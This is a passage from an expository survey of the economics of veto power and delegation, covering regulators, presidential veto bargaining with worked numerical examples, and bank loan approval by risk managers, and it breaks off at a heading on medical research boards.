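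Under this principle, before the board began work on oil and gas, the SEC could also have announced which rule would apply if it refused the board's standard. It could have chosen the rule furthest in the board's preferred direction that it would tolerate. Instead it had to weigh Statement 19 against a mixture of methods that nobody had chosen. However, accounting methods don't lie on a single scale as budgets do, and the SEC would have had to know which way the board leaned. The general bias towards business that Mattli and Büthe describe would have been a poor guide, because on this issue the board had resisted the small companies that complained most.

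### When the bias changes direction

The agency head always wants too much, but Mylovanov's working paper extends the principle to a wider class of preferences, which it calls regular. With regular preferences, a well-chosen default can reproduce any set of permitted decisions, including ones that are not optimal. The condition excludes an expert who wants more than the principal when the need is low and less than she does when it is high. It allows an expert with the opposite bias, who wants too little when the need is low and too much when it is high. The result does not cover arrangements that settle cases by lottery.

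In Mylovanov's counterexample the expert's ideal is ω/2 + 1/4, so he wants 0.35 when the need is 0.2 and 0.65 when it is 0.8. Suppose the principal wants to let him choose freely between 1/3 and 2/3. If she sets the default at the top of that range, as she would with the agency head, she will reject a request for 0.6, because she can infer from it that the need is 0.7, and 2/3 is closer to 0.7 than 0.6 is. A default of 1/3 fails in the same way for low requests.

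A default of exactly 1/2 reproduces this arrangement, although Mylovanov concluded that no default could. The expert's request is then always closer to the need than the default is, so the principal approves it. She can reject any request outside the range if she takes it as a sign that the need is 1/2. The example shows that the best place for the default is sometimes the middle of the range, where the two parties agree. It doesn't show that a veto must fail with such an expert. The principal would have no reason to impose this range anyway, since she does best to let this cautious expert choose freely. Mylovanov notes that a default of 1/2 achieves that too.

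### A written cap or a veto

A legislature that can commit itself to a default could presumably commit itself to a cap instead, and do without the veto. Mylovanov prefers the veto mainly because the principal has to specify only one decision, the default, while a written limit on the expert's choices may have to cover every case. Justice Byron White made a similar argument in 1983, dissenting when the Supreme Court struck down Congress's power to veto the decisions of executive agencies. He wrote that Congress would now have to either write laws detailed enough to cover endless special circumstances or give up its power to the agencies. The budget example understates this advantage of the veto, because its best written limit is also a single number.

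Mylovanov adds a legal reason. A principal who authorises an expert to act for her may be liable even for actions she had forbidden, if outsiders could reasonably think he had her authority. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable because one of its members issued an unofficial opinion that a company's product was unsafe, and a competitor used the opinion to drive the company out of business. Afterwards, the society adopted a rule that someone who had not helped write an opinion must approve it before release.

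A disadvantage of the veto is that the outcome depends more on what the parties expect of each other. Under a written cap, the agency head picks the budget he likes best. Under a veto, he has to know which requests the legislature will approve, and the legislature has to interpret them. Mylovanov showed that the optimal outcome is an equilibrium, but with a default of 0.9 there is also an equilibrium in which the legislature rejects every request and the budget is always 0.9. The legislature's expected loss would then be 0.243, almost three times its loss from ignoring the agency head and choosing 0.5. This equilibrium requires the legislature to take even a request for 0.2 as a sign that the need is above 0.55, which is hard to believe if it knows that the agency head exaggerates. Even so, a generous default is dangerous because it becomes the budget if communication breaks down.

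Lubensky and Schmidbauer gave a reason to expect the good equilibrium. They proved that, with equally likely needs and squared losses, it is the most informative equilibrium at this default and both parties prefer it to any other, so neither has a reason to hold out for a different one. In every equilibrium the budget is 0.9 whenever the need is above 0.8, because the legislature will never approve more. The equilibria can therefore differ only at lower needs, where the good one gives the agency head exactly what he wants. In any other equilibrium he must make some of those requests vaguer or settle for the default. This hurts him, and it also hurts the legislature by making the budget more erratic or more excessive. Mylovanov also points to evidence that real parties can agree on what to expect of each other, since Congress and NASA have put in writing how they expect NASA to carry out the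 laws that fund it.

The case for the good equilibrium is weaker when the best set of options has gaps. In an example from Jia's *Random Cap*, the need is either 0.4 or 0.9, and the principal wants to permit only those two decisions. If the default is 0.9, she would have to reject a request for 0.5 and get 0.9 instead. But the expert would most naturally ask for 0.5 when the need was 0.4, and a principal who understood this would approve it. If the default is 0.4, she could refuse 0.5, but the expert could ask for 1.0 when the need was 0.9, which would be just as hard to refuse. A written list of the two permitted decisions would hold under either default.

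## The presidential veto: when the informed side can only block

A US president knows more than the proposer about one thing, because Congress writes the bill but only he knows for certain whether he will sign it. The House and the SEC, by contrast, hold their vetoes over proposers who know more than they do. As Miller (2017) explains in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, the president must accept or reject a bill whole, so Congress can combine provisions he dislikes with others he badly wants. Congress can also override his veto with a two-thirds vote in each house.

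Here Congress is the proposer, the president is the veto holder and existing law is the default. Suppose the bill would fund a programme that now gets nothing, so the default is 0. Congress wants to spend 1 (say, $1 billion), and the president's ideal amount is somewhere between 0 and 1.

### When Congress knows what the president will sign

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal supplied the basic model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Their proposer knows the veto holder's preferences and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the president would like to spend 0.3, Congress passes a bill for 0.6. A veto would leave spending at 0, which is equally far from his ideal, so he gains nothing by refusing and signs. In general, Congress sends a bill for twice his ideal, up to a maximum of 1, so any president who wants at least 0.5 gets a bill for 1.

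The president who wants 0.3 ends up no better off than if the programme had never existed. His veto still changes policy, since without it Congress would spend 1. He never has to use it, which is why Cameron and McCarty (2004) warn in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* against judging the veto's power by the number of vetoes. The same caution applied to the SEC.

The override weakens the president's position. Congress needs the support of either the president or the member whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority, whichever is easier to satisfy. If that member wants 0.4, Congress can pass a bill for 0.8 even if the president objects.

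Congress gets nearly all the benefit of the deal because it makes the only offer. Miller shows that the advantage would pass to a president who could commit in advance to which bills he would sign. If he could commit to signing only a bill for 0.3, Congress would send him that bill, since it prefers 0.3 to nothing. But Congress knows that without such a commitment he would sign a bill for 0.5. Repeated offers from Congress would not help him either, since Cameron and McCarty report a proof by David Primo that they lead to the same bill as a single offer when both sides know each other's preferences.

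### Why uncertainty leads to a range of options

Now suppose that Congress does not know the president's ideal and thinks every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both sides have squared losses, as before. If Congress sends a single bill for an amount *a*, the president vetoes it when his ideal is below *a*/2. A larger bill is better for Congress if he signs it, but he is less likely to. The expected loss to Congress is

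*a*/2 + (1 − *a*/2)(1 − *a*)²,

where the first term covers vetoes and the second covers signatures. The loss is smallest at *a* = 2/3. The president then vetoes the bill one time in three, and the expected losses are 0.407 for Congress and 0.037 for him.

Congress can do better by authorising any amount from 2/3 to 1 and letting the president choose. A president who wants less than 2/3 behaves as he did before, but one who wants 0.9 now spends 0.9, which Congress prefers to 2/3. The change cannot hurt Congress and reduces its expected loss to 0.383.

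Congress should then lower the floor of the range as well. With a lower floor, some presidents who would have vetoed the bill sign it, and spending rises from 0 to the floor, but presidents who were already settling for the floor spend a little less. With a floor of *c*, Congress's loss is 1/3 + *c*³/6, which is smallest when *c* is 0. Congress therefore does best to offer every amount between the default and its own ideal. The president then spends exactly what he wants, so his loss is 0, and Congress's loss falls to 0.333.

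Kartik and colleagues' main finding is that the president fares as well as if he could set the budget himself, even though only Congress can propose and the model lets it commit to a list of options. He would gain from a real right to choose only if he wanted more than 1 or less than 0. He does this well because Congress does not know what he wants. A president who wants 0.3 gets 0.6 if Congress knows his preference and 0.3 if it does not.

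Congress can offer the president a range of options by authorising spending up to some limit. It can also consult him on several versions of a bill and pass the one he prefers, which is equivalent in the model. A company could similarly offer its safety officer a range by releasing an AI model in stages. Kartik and colleagues cite the funding of the Iraq war in 2007 as an example. Congress passed a bill that set a deadline of April 2008 for withdrawing the troops, and President George W. Bush vetoed it. The Democrats controlled both houses but lacked the votes to override him. The act he then signed replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress, which left him more discretion.

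### When Congress offers less than the full range

Whether Congress should allow the full range depends on how likely each of the president's possible ideals is and on how much Congress dislikes risk. If Congress banned amounts between 0.4 and 0.6, a president whose ideal fell in that gap would choose the nearer edge, as the agency head did. If ideals just below and just above 0.5 are equally likely, spending would vary more without rising on average, which hurts a Congress with squared losses. If the lower ideals are more likely, average spending would also fall.

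Any shorter list of options is the full range with gaps like this one cut out. Congress should therefore offer the full range if the density of the president's ideal points, meaning how likely each value is relative to the others, decreases from 0 to 1. This condition is sufficient whenever Congress is risk-averse or risk-neutral, but it is stricter than necessary for a Congress with squared losses. For that Congress, the full range is optimal exactly when *F*(*v*) − (1 − *v*)*f*(*v*) never falls as *v* rises, where *F*(*v*) is the probability that the president's ideal point is below *v* and *f*(*v*) is the density. The density may therefore rise, but not too steeply.

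The answer changes when the density of the president's ideal spending level rises steeply. Suppose the density is 2*v*, so that an ideal of 0.8 is twice as likely as one of 0.4, and Congress has linear losses, so that a miss twice as large is only twice as bad. Congress then cares only about average spending, and a gap in the range of options raises that average because more presidents move up to its top edge than down to its bottom edge. The best gap removes everything between 0 and 1, so Congress sends a single bill for 1. The president vetoes it a quarter of the time, but spending averages 0.75, compared with 0.67 if the president could choose any level from 0 to 1.

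Squared losses make Congress more cautious. With the same density, it does best to offer every amount from 0.5 to 1, which gives an expected loss of 0.161, compared with 0.167 for the full range and 0.25 for a bill for 1 alone. Insisting on exactly 1 is never best with squared losses, because accepting slightly less adds almost no loss and avoids some vetoes.

Kartik and colleagues show that a range with a floor is also best for many familiar distributions, including the bell curve. As Congress becomes surer of the president's ideal, the range shrinks towards the single offer in Romer and Rosenthal's model. If that ideal is 0.45, for example, the floor approaches 0.9. But if the president is probably either hostile to the programme or enthusiastic about it, Congress may do better to offer some low amounts and the full 1, with nothing in between.

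The full range also requires some chance that the president wants to spend nothing, or close to it. If Congress were sure that he wanted to spend at least 0.2, it would not offer less than 0.4, because any such president would rather spend 0.4 than nothing.

### Why closer preferences bring less freedom

An expert like the agency head gets more freedom when his bias is smaller, but a veto holder gets less. When all ideals are equally likely, the president wants 0.5 on average, and Congress offers everything from 0 to 1. When the density is 2*v*, he wants 0.67 on average, which is closer to what Congress wants, yet Congress raises its lowest offer to 0.5. A president who wants 0.3 must then settle for 0.5, and one who wants 0.2 vetoes the bill and gets nothing.

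Congress gives the president a choice only because he might otherwise veto the bill, whereas a legislature gives an agency head freedom in order to use what the agency head knows. The more likely the president is to agree, the less freedom Congress needs to offer him. Kartik and colleagues prove this for ranges with a floor, provided that higher ideal policies for the president become relatively more likely across the whole scale. They also prove that a more risk-averse Congress offers a wider range.

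Political scientists have mostly stressed the opposite pattern, in which Congress leaves more discretion to presidents who share its views. Both motives probably shape most real bills, which makes either prediction hard to test.

Kartik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to criminal trials, where the prosecutor proposes charges and the jury can always acquit. A prosecutor who expects a severe jury may want to charge only murder, so that jurors who would have preferred manslaughter convict on murder. US courts have a doctrine of lesser-included offences, which allows a jury to convict of a less serious crime that the prosecutor did not charge. In the model, this forces the prosecutor to offer the full range of charges. The rule makes no difference to a prosecutor who fears an acquittal enough to offer the full range anyway, but it removes an advantage from one who does not. Someone who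 can only block may therefore need such a rule most when the proposer is confident of agreement.

### Threats before the bill

Presidents usually say what they think of a bill before Congress passes it. Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, added a speech by the president to Romer and Rosenthal's model. The president is neither penalized for what he says nor bound by it, and Congress then makes one offer. Matthews found that the speech can lead to at most two different bills, the one Congress likes best and a compromise.

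As with the agency head's advice, Congress would not believe a more precise message. A president who wanted 0.3 would claim to want less, to avoid a bill for 0.6. He can usefully tell Congress only whether he is likely to accept its preferred bill.

In the example with equally likely ideals and squared losses, a president who wants more than about 0.79 signals that he will sign, and Congress sends him a bill for 1. Any other president threatens a veto, and Congress offers 0.586. The threat lowers the offer, which would have been 0.667 if he had said nothing. More than a third of the threats are bluffs, because presidents who want between 0.5 and 0.79 would have signed a bill for 1. Congress cannot tell them apart from the presidents who would veto it. The president never vetoes a bill for 1, because only presidents who will sign it ask for it. He vetoes the compromise of 0.586 if he wants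 less than 0.29.

| What happens | Expected loss to Congress | Expected loss to the president | Chance of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress knows the president's ideal | 0.167 | 0.083 | none |
| Congress guesses and sends one bill | 0.407 | 0.037 | 33% |
| The president threatens or consents, then Congress sends one bill | 0.379 | 0.023 | 29% |
| Congress offers the full range | 0.333 | 0 | none |

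Talk helps both sides, but less than a range does. Congress could reduce its loss from 0.379 to 0.375 by promising to answer every threat with a bill for 0.5. Without a way to bind itself, it would break the promise, because after hearing the threat it would prefer to send a bill for 0.586. There is also always an equilibrium in which Congress ignores what the president says, so the president gains nothing by speaking.

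### Bills after a veto

After a veto, Congress can send the president a revised bill. When President Obama vetoed a bill in July 2016, he told Congress that he would sign a version that addressed his concerns. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) models a Congress that can keep sending new bills until the president signs one, but cannot promise in advance what it will send.

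The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a seller who can always cut the price later will struggle to charge a high price now, because patient buyers wait. A patient president might likewise veto one bill after another while Congress lowers the amount. If Congress lowers it in small steps, he could sign when it reaches roughly what he wants, and the outcome would be close to what he would choose from the full range. Congress loses almost nothing by this when the full range is its best offer anyway, as when the president's possible ideal amounts are all equally likely. When Congress would prefer to set a floor, it has to convince the president that it won't go below it.

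Ali and colleagues found a way for Congress to do so, which they call leapfrogging. Suppose losses are linear and Congress knows that the president wants either 0.4 or 0.75, with an 80% chance of 0.75. He would sign a bill for 0.8 in either case. Congress would do better if it could commit to offering only 0.5 and 1. The president who wants 0.4 would take 0.5, and the president who wants 0.75 could take 1, since it is as close to what he wants as 0.5 is. Spending would average 0.9.

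Congress cannot achieve this by starting at 1 and lowering its offer. After a veto it would be tempted to send a bill for 0.8, which either president would sign, so the president who wants 0.75 would veto the first bill and wait. But Congress can start with a bill for slightly less than 0.5. The president who wants 0.4 signs it because he expects nothing better. The president who wants 0.75 vetoes it because he expects a bill for 1. Congress learns from the veto which president it faces and has no reason to offer less than 1, which he would sign because he prefers it to no programme.

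This works because a president can find a bill too small as well as too large, whereas no buyer finds a price too low. Ali and colleagues prove a general version. When a range with a floor is best for Congress and both sides are patient, there is an equilibrium in which Congress does almost as well as if it had committed to that range. Under fairly mild conditions, there is also an equilibrium in which Congress gives way step by step and the president gets roughly what he wants. They suggest that which equilibrium occurs depends on norms. A veto holder can therefore end up with the full range even if the proposer never offers a choice, but only if the proposer can propose another bill after a veto and both sides expect the proposer to give way.

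### Vetoes and concessions since 1945

Vetoes are rare, as one would expect if Congress mostly writes bills that the president will sign. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, counts 434 vetoes from 1945 to 1992, or about 2% of the legislation Congress passed. For very important bills under divided government, when the president's party does not control Congress, the rate was as high as 20%.

Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, looked for concessions directly by comparing the president's objections to 443 bills from the same period with what Congress finally passed. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of these bills. Congress made some concessions on 63 of them, gave way completely on 10, all of which were signed, and conceded nothing on 33, all of which were vetoed. These counts overstate how often threats fail, because the sample includes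 every veto of a non-minor bill but only some of the bills that presidents signed.

The study compared Matthews's model with another in which breaking a threat hurts the president, so he always carries it out unless Congress meets his terms. After weighting for the sample, Cameron and colleagues estimate that in 53% of the cases with a threat, Congress conceded only part of what the president wanted and he signed anyway, which contradicts the second model. Matthews's model allows for this because many threats in it are bluffs. It is also harder to refute, because it always has an equilibrium in which threats have no effect. To test it, Cameron and colleagues had to assume that threats have an effect whenever the model allows it, and that presidents otherwise make none. They also left out bills that never passed, so they could not count bills that failed because of a threat.

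Congress sometimes sends the president a popular bill that it knows he will veto, in order to make him look extreme to voters, so uncertainty about the president does not explain every veto. Cameron gives the family leave bill vetoed by George H. W. Bush as the usual example. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, Gilmour tested this explanation against uncertainty by asking whether people at the time had expected the vetoes. Cameron and McCarty report that newspapers had predicted most of them. This counts against the theory that vetoes happen because Congress guessed wrong. It counts less against the claim that uncertainty shapes the much larger number of bills that presidents sign, because a study of vetoes cannot test that claim.

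### Wishes and facts

All of these models are limited to cases where the president's private information concerns only his own wishes. Congress wants to spend 1 whatever he thinks, and it cares about his ideal only because it needs his signature. The agency head, by contrast, knows how much money the programme needs, which the legislature wants to find out. Kartik and colleagues say their analysis could be extended to such knowledge, but their results do not show what a proposer would offer a veto holder who knew facts that might change the proposer's mind.

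Their result can still help a principal who is neither the proposer nor the veto holder. In the earlier budget example, where the agency head had to choose between a third party's proposal of 0.6 and the fallback of 0, the legislature's expected loss was 0.045. Now suppose the third party always wants a budget of 1, has squared losses, does not know the need and may offer a range. The agency head wants 0.1 more than the need, so his ideal is never below 0.1, and the third party's best offer is every budget from 0.2 to 1. The agency head then chooses a budget close to the need, and the legislature's expected loss falls to 0.011, just above the 0.010 it would lose by letting him set the budget outright.

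This benefit disappears if the third party knows the need too. It would then know exactly what the agency head would accept, and it would propose twice his ideal budget, capped at 1. He would approve every such proposal, and the legislature's expected loss would rise to 0.141, compared with 0.083 if it ignored both of them and set the budget at 0.5.

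## Bank loans: vetoing a proposer who always wants a yes

A loan officer whose pay depends on how much he lends resembles the Congress that wanted to spend 1 whatever the president thought. He wants the bank to approve every applicant, including those who will probably not repay. Many banks therefore let a second department reject his loans. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studies this arrangement at a major European mortgage lender.

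A loan officer at the bank entered the applicant's income, debts and house value into a computer system, which produced a rating from 1 (best) to 12 and the ratio of the loan to the house's value. If both figures were good enough, he could grant the loan alone. Otherwise the application went to a risk manager, who earned a fixed salary, read the documents without speaking to the applicant, and accepted or rejected the loan. Berg describes a couple who wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishing. Nobody had counted the cost of the work, and their income could not have covered it. The officer had reason to overlook this, but the risk manager refused the loan.

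In this arrangement the bank is the principal, the loan officer is both expert and proposer, and the risk manager is the veto holder. After a refusal the bank makes no loan. (Bankers use "default" for a borrower's failure to repay, so "fallback" is the safer word here for what follows a veto.)

The officer's bias can cost the bank money. *Do loan officers' incentives lead to lax lending standards* found that borrowers defaulted 28% more often after a change in officers' incentives. The officers relied more on their own judgement, which did not help predict who would default, and the extra loans lost money.

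### When the threat of refusal stops a proposal

Dessein found that a veto usually serves the principal worse than full delegation, because the expert distorts his proposals to get them past her. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (Marino, 2007) shows that a veto can still be better if it deters the expert from proposing poor projects that he would carry out under full delegation, and if such projects are common enough. Marino's examples are a manager who needs approval for an investment, and school districts in states such as Oregon and New York, which must put their spending proposals to the voters.

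Suppose the right loan for an applicant is between nothing and €100,000, and the officer always wants to lend €10,000 more than is right. Left to himself, he would lend €10,000 to an applicant who should get nothing. If the bank has a veto, it will refuse a request for €10,000, because the applicant probably should get nothing. The officer could ask for €20,000 instead, but that is €10,000 more than he wants to lend, and lending nothing is €10,000 less, so he gains nothing by asking and may as well drop the case.

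The veto still makes his other small requests vague, as it did with committee bills close to existing law. In one equilibrium he asks for €20,000 when the right amount is up to €20,000, and for €40,000 when it is between €20,000 and €30,000. When the right amount is above €30,000, he asks for exactly what he wants. If all right amounts are equally likely, this vagueness raises the bank's expected loss on applicants who should get a loan from 0.010 under full delegation to 0.012, on the scale of the budget example. On applicants who should get nothing, the veto cuts the loss from 0.010 to zero. The veto is therefore better than full delegation if more than a sixth of all applicants should get nothing.

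This officer drops a case because he too dislikes lending far too much. An officer who simply earns more on a bigger loan doesn't mind lending too much, and if asking has no downside for him, he will ask for the maximum every time.

### Refusing at random

Hu and Lei (2025), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, study an expert whose preferences do not depend on the facts, such as a financial adviser who recommends whatever pays the highest commission. He would pick the same item from any given list of permitted options whatever he knew, so his choice would reveal none of his information.

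In their example, a political adviser proposes either a mild or an aggressive new policy to a policymaker, who can also keep the existing policy. There are two equally likely situations, one suited to the mild policy and the other to the aggressive policy, and only the adviser knows which one holds. The policymaker gains 1 from a new policy that suits the situation, loses 3 from one that does not, and gets 0 from keeping the existing policy. In either situation, the adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from the existing one.

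If the adviser could decide, he would choose the aggressive policy every time, and the policymaker's expected payoff would be −1. She does better to ignore him and keep the existing policy, for a payoff of 0. But she can also promise to approve every mild proposal and to approve aggressive proposals only half the time, at random. The adviser then expects 1 from either proposal, so he has no reason to lie. If he proposes the policy that suits the situation, her expected payoff is

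½ × 1 + ½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = ¾.

With full information she could get 1 instead of 3/4. She loses the difference by refusing half of the aggressive proposals, all of which are good. Hu and Lei note that no other arrangement that gives the adviser a reason to be truthful would earn her more.

The scheme works only if the policymaker commits to refusing at random. Once she has received an aggressive proposal and believes it, approving it would give her 1 and refusing it 0, so she would like to break her promise. If the adviser expects her to, he will propose the aggressive policy in both situations, and she will again refuse everything. A weaker version can work without commitment. Suppose the adviser proposes the aggressive policy whenever it is suitable and also in a third of the cases where the mild one would be. Aggressive proposals are then right three times in four, so the policymaker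 is indifferent between approving and refusing them and is willing to refuse half. Her expected payoff is 1/3, less than half of what she would get by committing.

She also has to approve aggressive proposals at the right rate. If she approved 60% of them, the adviser would always propose the aggressive policy, and her payoff would be −0.6. If she approved 40%, he would always propose the mild policy, and her payoff would be −1. Even at exactly 50%, he is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so she relies on him to tell the truth.

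Hu and Lei prove a general version for a principal who is more risk-averse than the expert when choosing among the new options. Her best arrangement may randomize between the proposal and the fallback, but never between two new options. A bank whose officers earn more on larger loans could apply this by approving every modest request and rejecting a fixed share of the large ones at random. It would have to turn away customers it expected would repay, and its officers would have to believe it would keep doing so.

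### Two screeners

The risk manager in Berg's bank forms her own opinion of the loan rather than just ratifying the officer's proposal. In 1986 Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed how the arrangement of screeners affects the quality of decisions. Suppose each screener passes 90% of good loans and 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Good loans approved | Bad loans approved |
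|---|---|---|
| One screener decides | 90% | 30% |
| Both must approve | 81% | 9% |
| Either may approve | 99% | 51% |

Requiring both screeners to agree gives each of them a veto. Compared with a single screener, this rule cuts bad loans by more than two thirds but rejects nine more of every hundred good applicants. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much good loans earn and bad loans lose. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants are good, a good loan earns €5,000 and a bad one loses €50,000. The bank earns about €320,000 if both must approve, €255,000 if one screener decides, and €191,000 if either may approve. If a bad loan loses only €10,000, the order reverses, and the bank earns €394,500 if either may approve, €375,000 if one screener decides, and €355,500 if both must approve.

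A single screener's approval rates lie halfway between those of the two joint rules, so one of the joint rules is always at least as good as a single screener if we ignore the cost of the extra screening. Requiring both screeners to agree is the better joint rule when approving every bad applicant would lose more than three sevenths of what approving every good one would earn.

### How a second opinion changes the first

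Those figures assume that each screener judges the same way under every rule. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, build on Sah and Stiglitz's work but drop that assumption. Their expert wants the project to go ahead more than the principal does and adjusts his judgement to the procedure.

Suppose half of all applicants are sound, and the bank gains 1 from a sound loan and loses 1 on a bad one. The officer examines each applicant and learns the probability that the loan is sound, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The bank wants to lend whenever this probability is above one half. The officer shares the bank's gains and losses but also gets a bonus of 1 when a loan turns out well, so he gains 2 from a sound loan and loses 1 on a bad one. He therefore wants to lend whenever the probability is above one third.

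If the bank has no information of its own, the outcome is the same whether the proposer decides or only advises. When he recommends a loan, the probability that it is sound averages two thirds, so the bank follows his advice. Its expected payoff is 0.222 either way, compared with 0.25 if he shared its aims. A veto would not change this, because the bank would have no grounds for refusing one request and approving another. In the budget example, full delegation was better than advice because the agency head had to make his advice vague to be believed. Here the bank can only lend or refuse, so a vaguer or more precise message would not help either side.

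Advice and full delegation remain equivalent only while the bias is small enough. If a bad loan costs the bank 2 instead of 1, the bank will follow a recommendation only if the officer's own cutoff is at least one third, which requires a bonus of at most 3. With a larger bonus, the bank does better to ignore him and lend to nobody than to let him decide.

The procedures lead to different outcomes once the bank has evidence of its own. Suppose an underwriter who shares the bank's aims also examines each applicant, independently and just as accurately. If a bad loan again costs 1 and the bonus is 1, the outcomes are as follows.

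| Arrangement | Officer says yes above | Underwriter says yes above | Bank's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides alone | 33% | – | 0.222 |
| Underwriter decides alone | – | 50% | 0.250 |
| Both must agree | 17% | 41% | 0.284 |
| Officer advises, underwriter decides | 22% | 39% after a yes, 89% after a no | 0.293 |

When both must agree, the officer's yes matters only if the underwriter also says yes, and her yes is evidence that the loan is sound. He can therefore be less careful, and he approves applicants even when he puts their chance of being sound as low as 17%. He passes 69% of bad applicants, compared with the 44% he would pass if he decided alone. The underwriter also lowers the chance she requires, from 50% to 41%, because his yes is some evidence that the loan is sound.

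When he only advises, she lends without his support if her own evidence is very strong and refuses even with his support if her evidence is weak. His advice decides the outcome only when her own estimate is between 39% and 89%. He can no longer count on her having very strong evidence when his advice is decisive, so he is somewhat more careful.

Garfagnini and colleagues prove that, in this model, requiring the underwriter and the officer to agree is always worse for the principal than advice. It is also worse than letting the underwriter decide the clear cases and hand the doubtful ones to the officer, which produces the same outcome as a plain yes or no from him. Bias explains only part of the disadvantage. Even if the officer shared the bank's aims exactly, the bank would get only 0.296 when both must agree, against 0.313 with advice, because a very confident underwriter could not lend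 if a doubtful officer said no.

More detailed advice, such as a grade instead of a yes or no, does better still. So does having the underwriter commit to ignoring some of her own evidence, since this can make the officer apply a higher standard. But in the example the two-yes rule earns only 3% less than advice would, and it is far better than letting the officer decide alone.

### What happened at the European bank

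With Berg's data, we can compare loans that a risk manager could veto with loans that an officer decided alone. The working-paper version covers 76,372 mortgage applications between February 2008 and September 2011, of which about 11% needed a risk manager's approval. Within two years, 3.18% of borrowers whose loans had needed approval defaulted, compared with 2.81% of the others. But the bank sent its riskiest applications for approval, so we can learn little from this difference about what the approval achieved.

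Berg dealt with the problem in two ways. One uses a change in May 2009, when the bank extended the approval requirement to more combinations of rating and loan size. Before the change, default rates for the affected and unaffected combinations had moved in parallel. Afterwards, the odds of default for the affected combinations fell by almost 60% relative to the rest.

The other method compares loans just either side of the new threshold. Among loans for 90% to 100% of the house's value, an officer could still approve an applicant rated 5 without a risk manager, but needed a risk manager's approval for one rated 6. The applicants rated 6 defaulted less often, despite their worse rating, and Berg estimates that the approval requirement cut the default rate by 2.8 percentage points, from 4.36%. There was no such drop at the same rating before May 2009. Officers could have avoided the requirement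 by altering the figures they entered, but Berg could see their original entries, and accounting for such changes reduced the estimate only slightly.

The bank would not have gained from fewer defaults if it had turned away profitable customers, as a cautious veto holder may. Berg's rough calculation supposes that requiring approval halves a default rate of 5% and reduces the number of loans by a third. The loans not made would then have had a default rate of 10% over two years (Berg's text gives 15%, which does not follow from his formula). The bank expected to recover about 70% of the money on riskier loans that defaulted, so the loans not made would have lost roughly 1.5% a year, against margins of about 1%. On those figures the refusals saved the bank money, though less than the fall in defaults might suggest.

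It is less clear how the risk managers achieved this. They accepted about 80% of the applications they reviewed, yet a reviewed application was a third less likely to end in a loan than one the officer could approve alone. Some weak applications may have been dropped without a formal refusal, although the two groups of applicants also differed in other ways. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints in the Catholic Church. The advocate knew no more than the proposers and rarely defeated a candidate, because his presence made them careful. Marino's argument for the veto rests on the same effect. In the discussant's slides *Session on "Risk Management"*, DeYoung (2014) accepted that the risk managers' effect was large and robust but wanted to know more about its cause.

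### A veto with an appeal

European supervisors let each bank decide whether to give its head of risk a veto. The European Banking Authority's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) covers vetoes over decisions made below board level, such as loans or investments. A bank that grants a veto should specify what it covers, how staff can escalate or appeal a refusal, and how the board will be involved.

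Even without a veto, the head of risk should be able to challenge decisions and have the objections recorded, and a decision that the head opposes should face a stricter approval process. To protect the veto holder's independence, the draft also requires the board members who supervise the management to approve the removal of a head of risk, and it recommends that the pay of risk staff not depend on the business they check.

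If a refusal can be appealed, the veto is closer to advice than to a rule that requires two approvals, because someone can still approve the loan. Advice is the better of the two in Garfagnini and colleagues' model, but its advantage here depends on a board that can judge the case for itself. If the board hears appeals only from executives who want the loan, and has no time to investigate further, the right to appeal mostly helps the biased side.

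### What refusals do to the search for good loans

Officers also have to find applicants, and a bank that often overrules them may give them less reason to look. Aghion and Tirole analyse this in a model where both sides investigate possible projects. The agent learns which projects are worthwhile with probability *e*, which he raises by working harder, and the principal does so with probability *E*. If she has formal authority and is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is uninformed, she approves his. He therefore works until the extra effort costs him as much as he expects to gain from it:

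(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*),

where *b* is his benefit from his favourite project and *g*′(*e*) is the cost of a little more effort. The more often she is informed, the less his effort is worth to him.

Suppose *b* is 0.8 and his effort costs *e*²/2, so that he finds a project with probability 0.8 × (1 − *E*). The principal gains 1 from her favourite project and 0.8, on average, from his. If she never investigates, her expected payoff is 0.64. If she is informed a quarter of the time, his chance of finding a project falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and her payoff falls to 0.61, before subtracting the cost of her own inquiries. She does better than by leaving him alone only when she is informed about half the time, which gives her 0.66.

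In this model, a principal who overrules the agent replaces his project with her own, which a veto holder cannot do. A right to refuse bad projects can even make the agent work harder. Suppose the officer could lend to a weak applicant without any search, gaining 0.5 himself but causing the bank a loss. With full authority, he would gain only 0.3 more by finding his favourite loan, so his chance of finding it would fall to 0.3. If the bank could refuse the weak applicant but otherwise left the officer alone, that chance would return to 0.8. Aghion and Tirole therefore suggest ruling out such projects in advance or, if their faults emerge only later, keeping a veto over them.

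The harm comes from refusing or replacing projects that were good enough. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal who works repeatedly with the same agent can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. The bank Berg studied did something similar. It left 89% of applications to the officers and made what Berg calls an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of the rest. His default figures cannot show whether the officers looked less hard for good borrowers once more of their loans needed approval.

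Another way to preserve initiative is to let the agent start without permission and stop him later if necessary. Stopping a project already under way is costly, so the principal will do it only when the project is doing serious harm, and the agent can expect her to leave most of his choices alone. Aghion and Tirole find that this gives him more initiative than requiring prior approval, but less than full delegation. The arrangement is of little use to a mortgage lender, which cannot easily take back the money once the borrower has bought the house.

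## Medical research: boards that may stop a study but not start one

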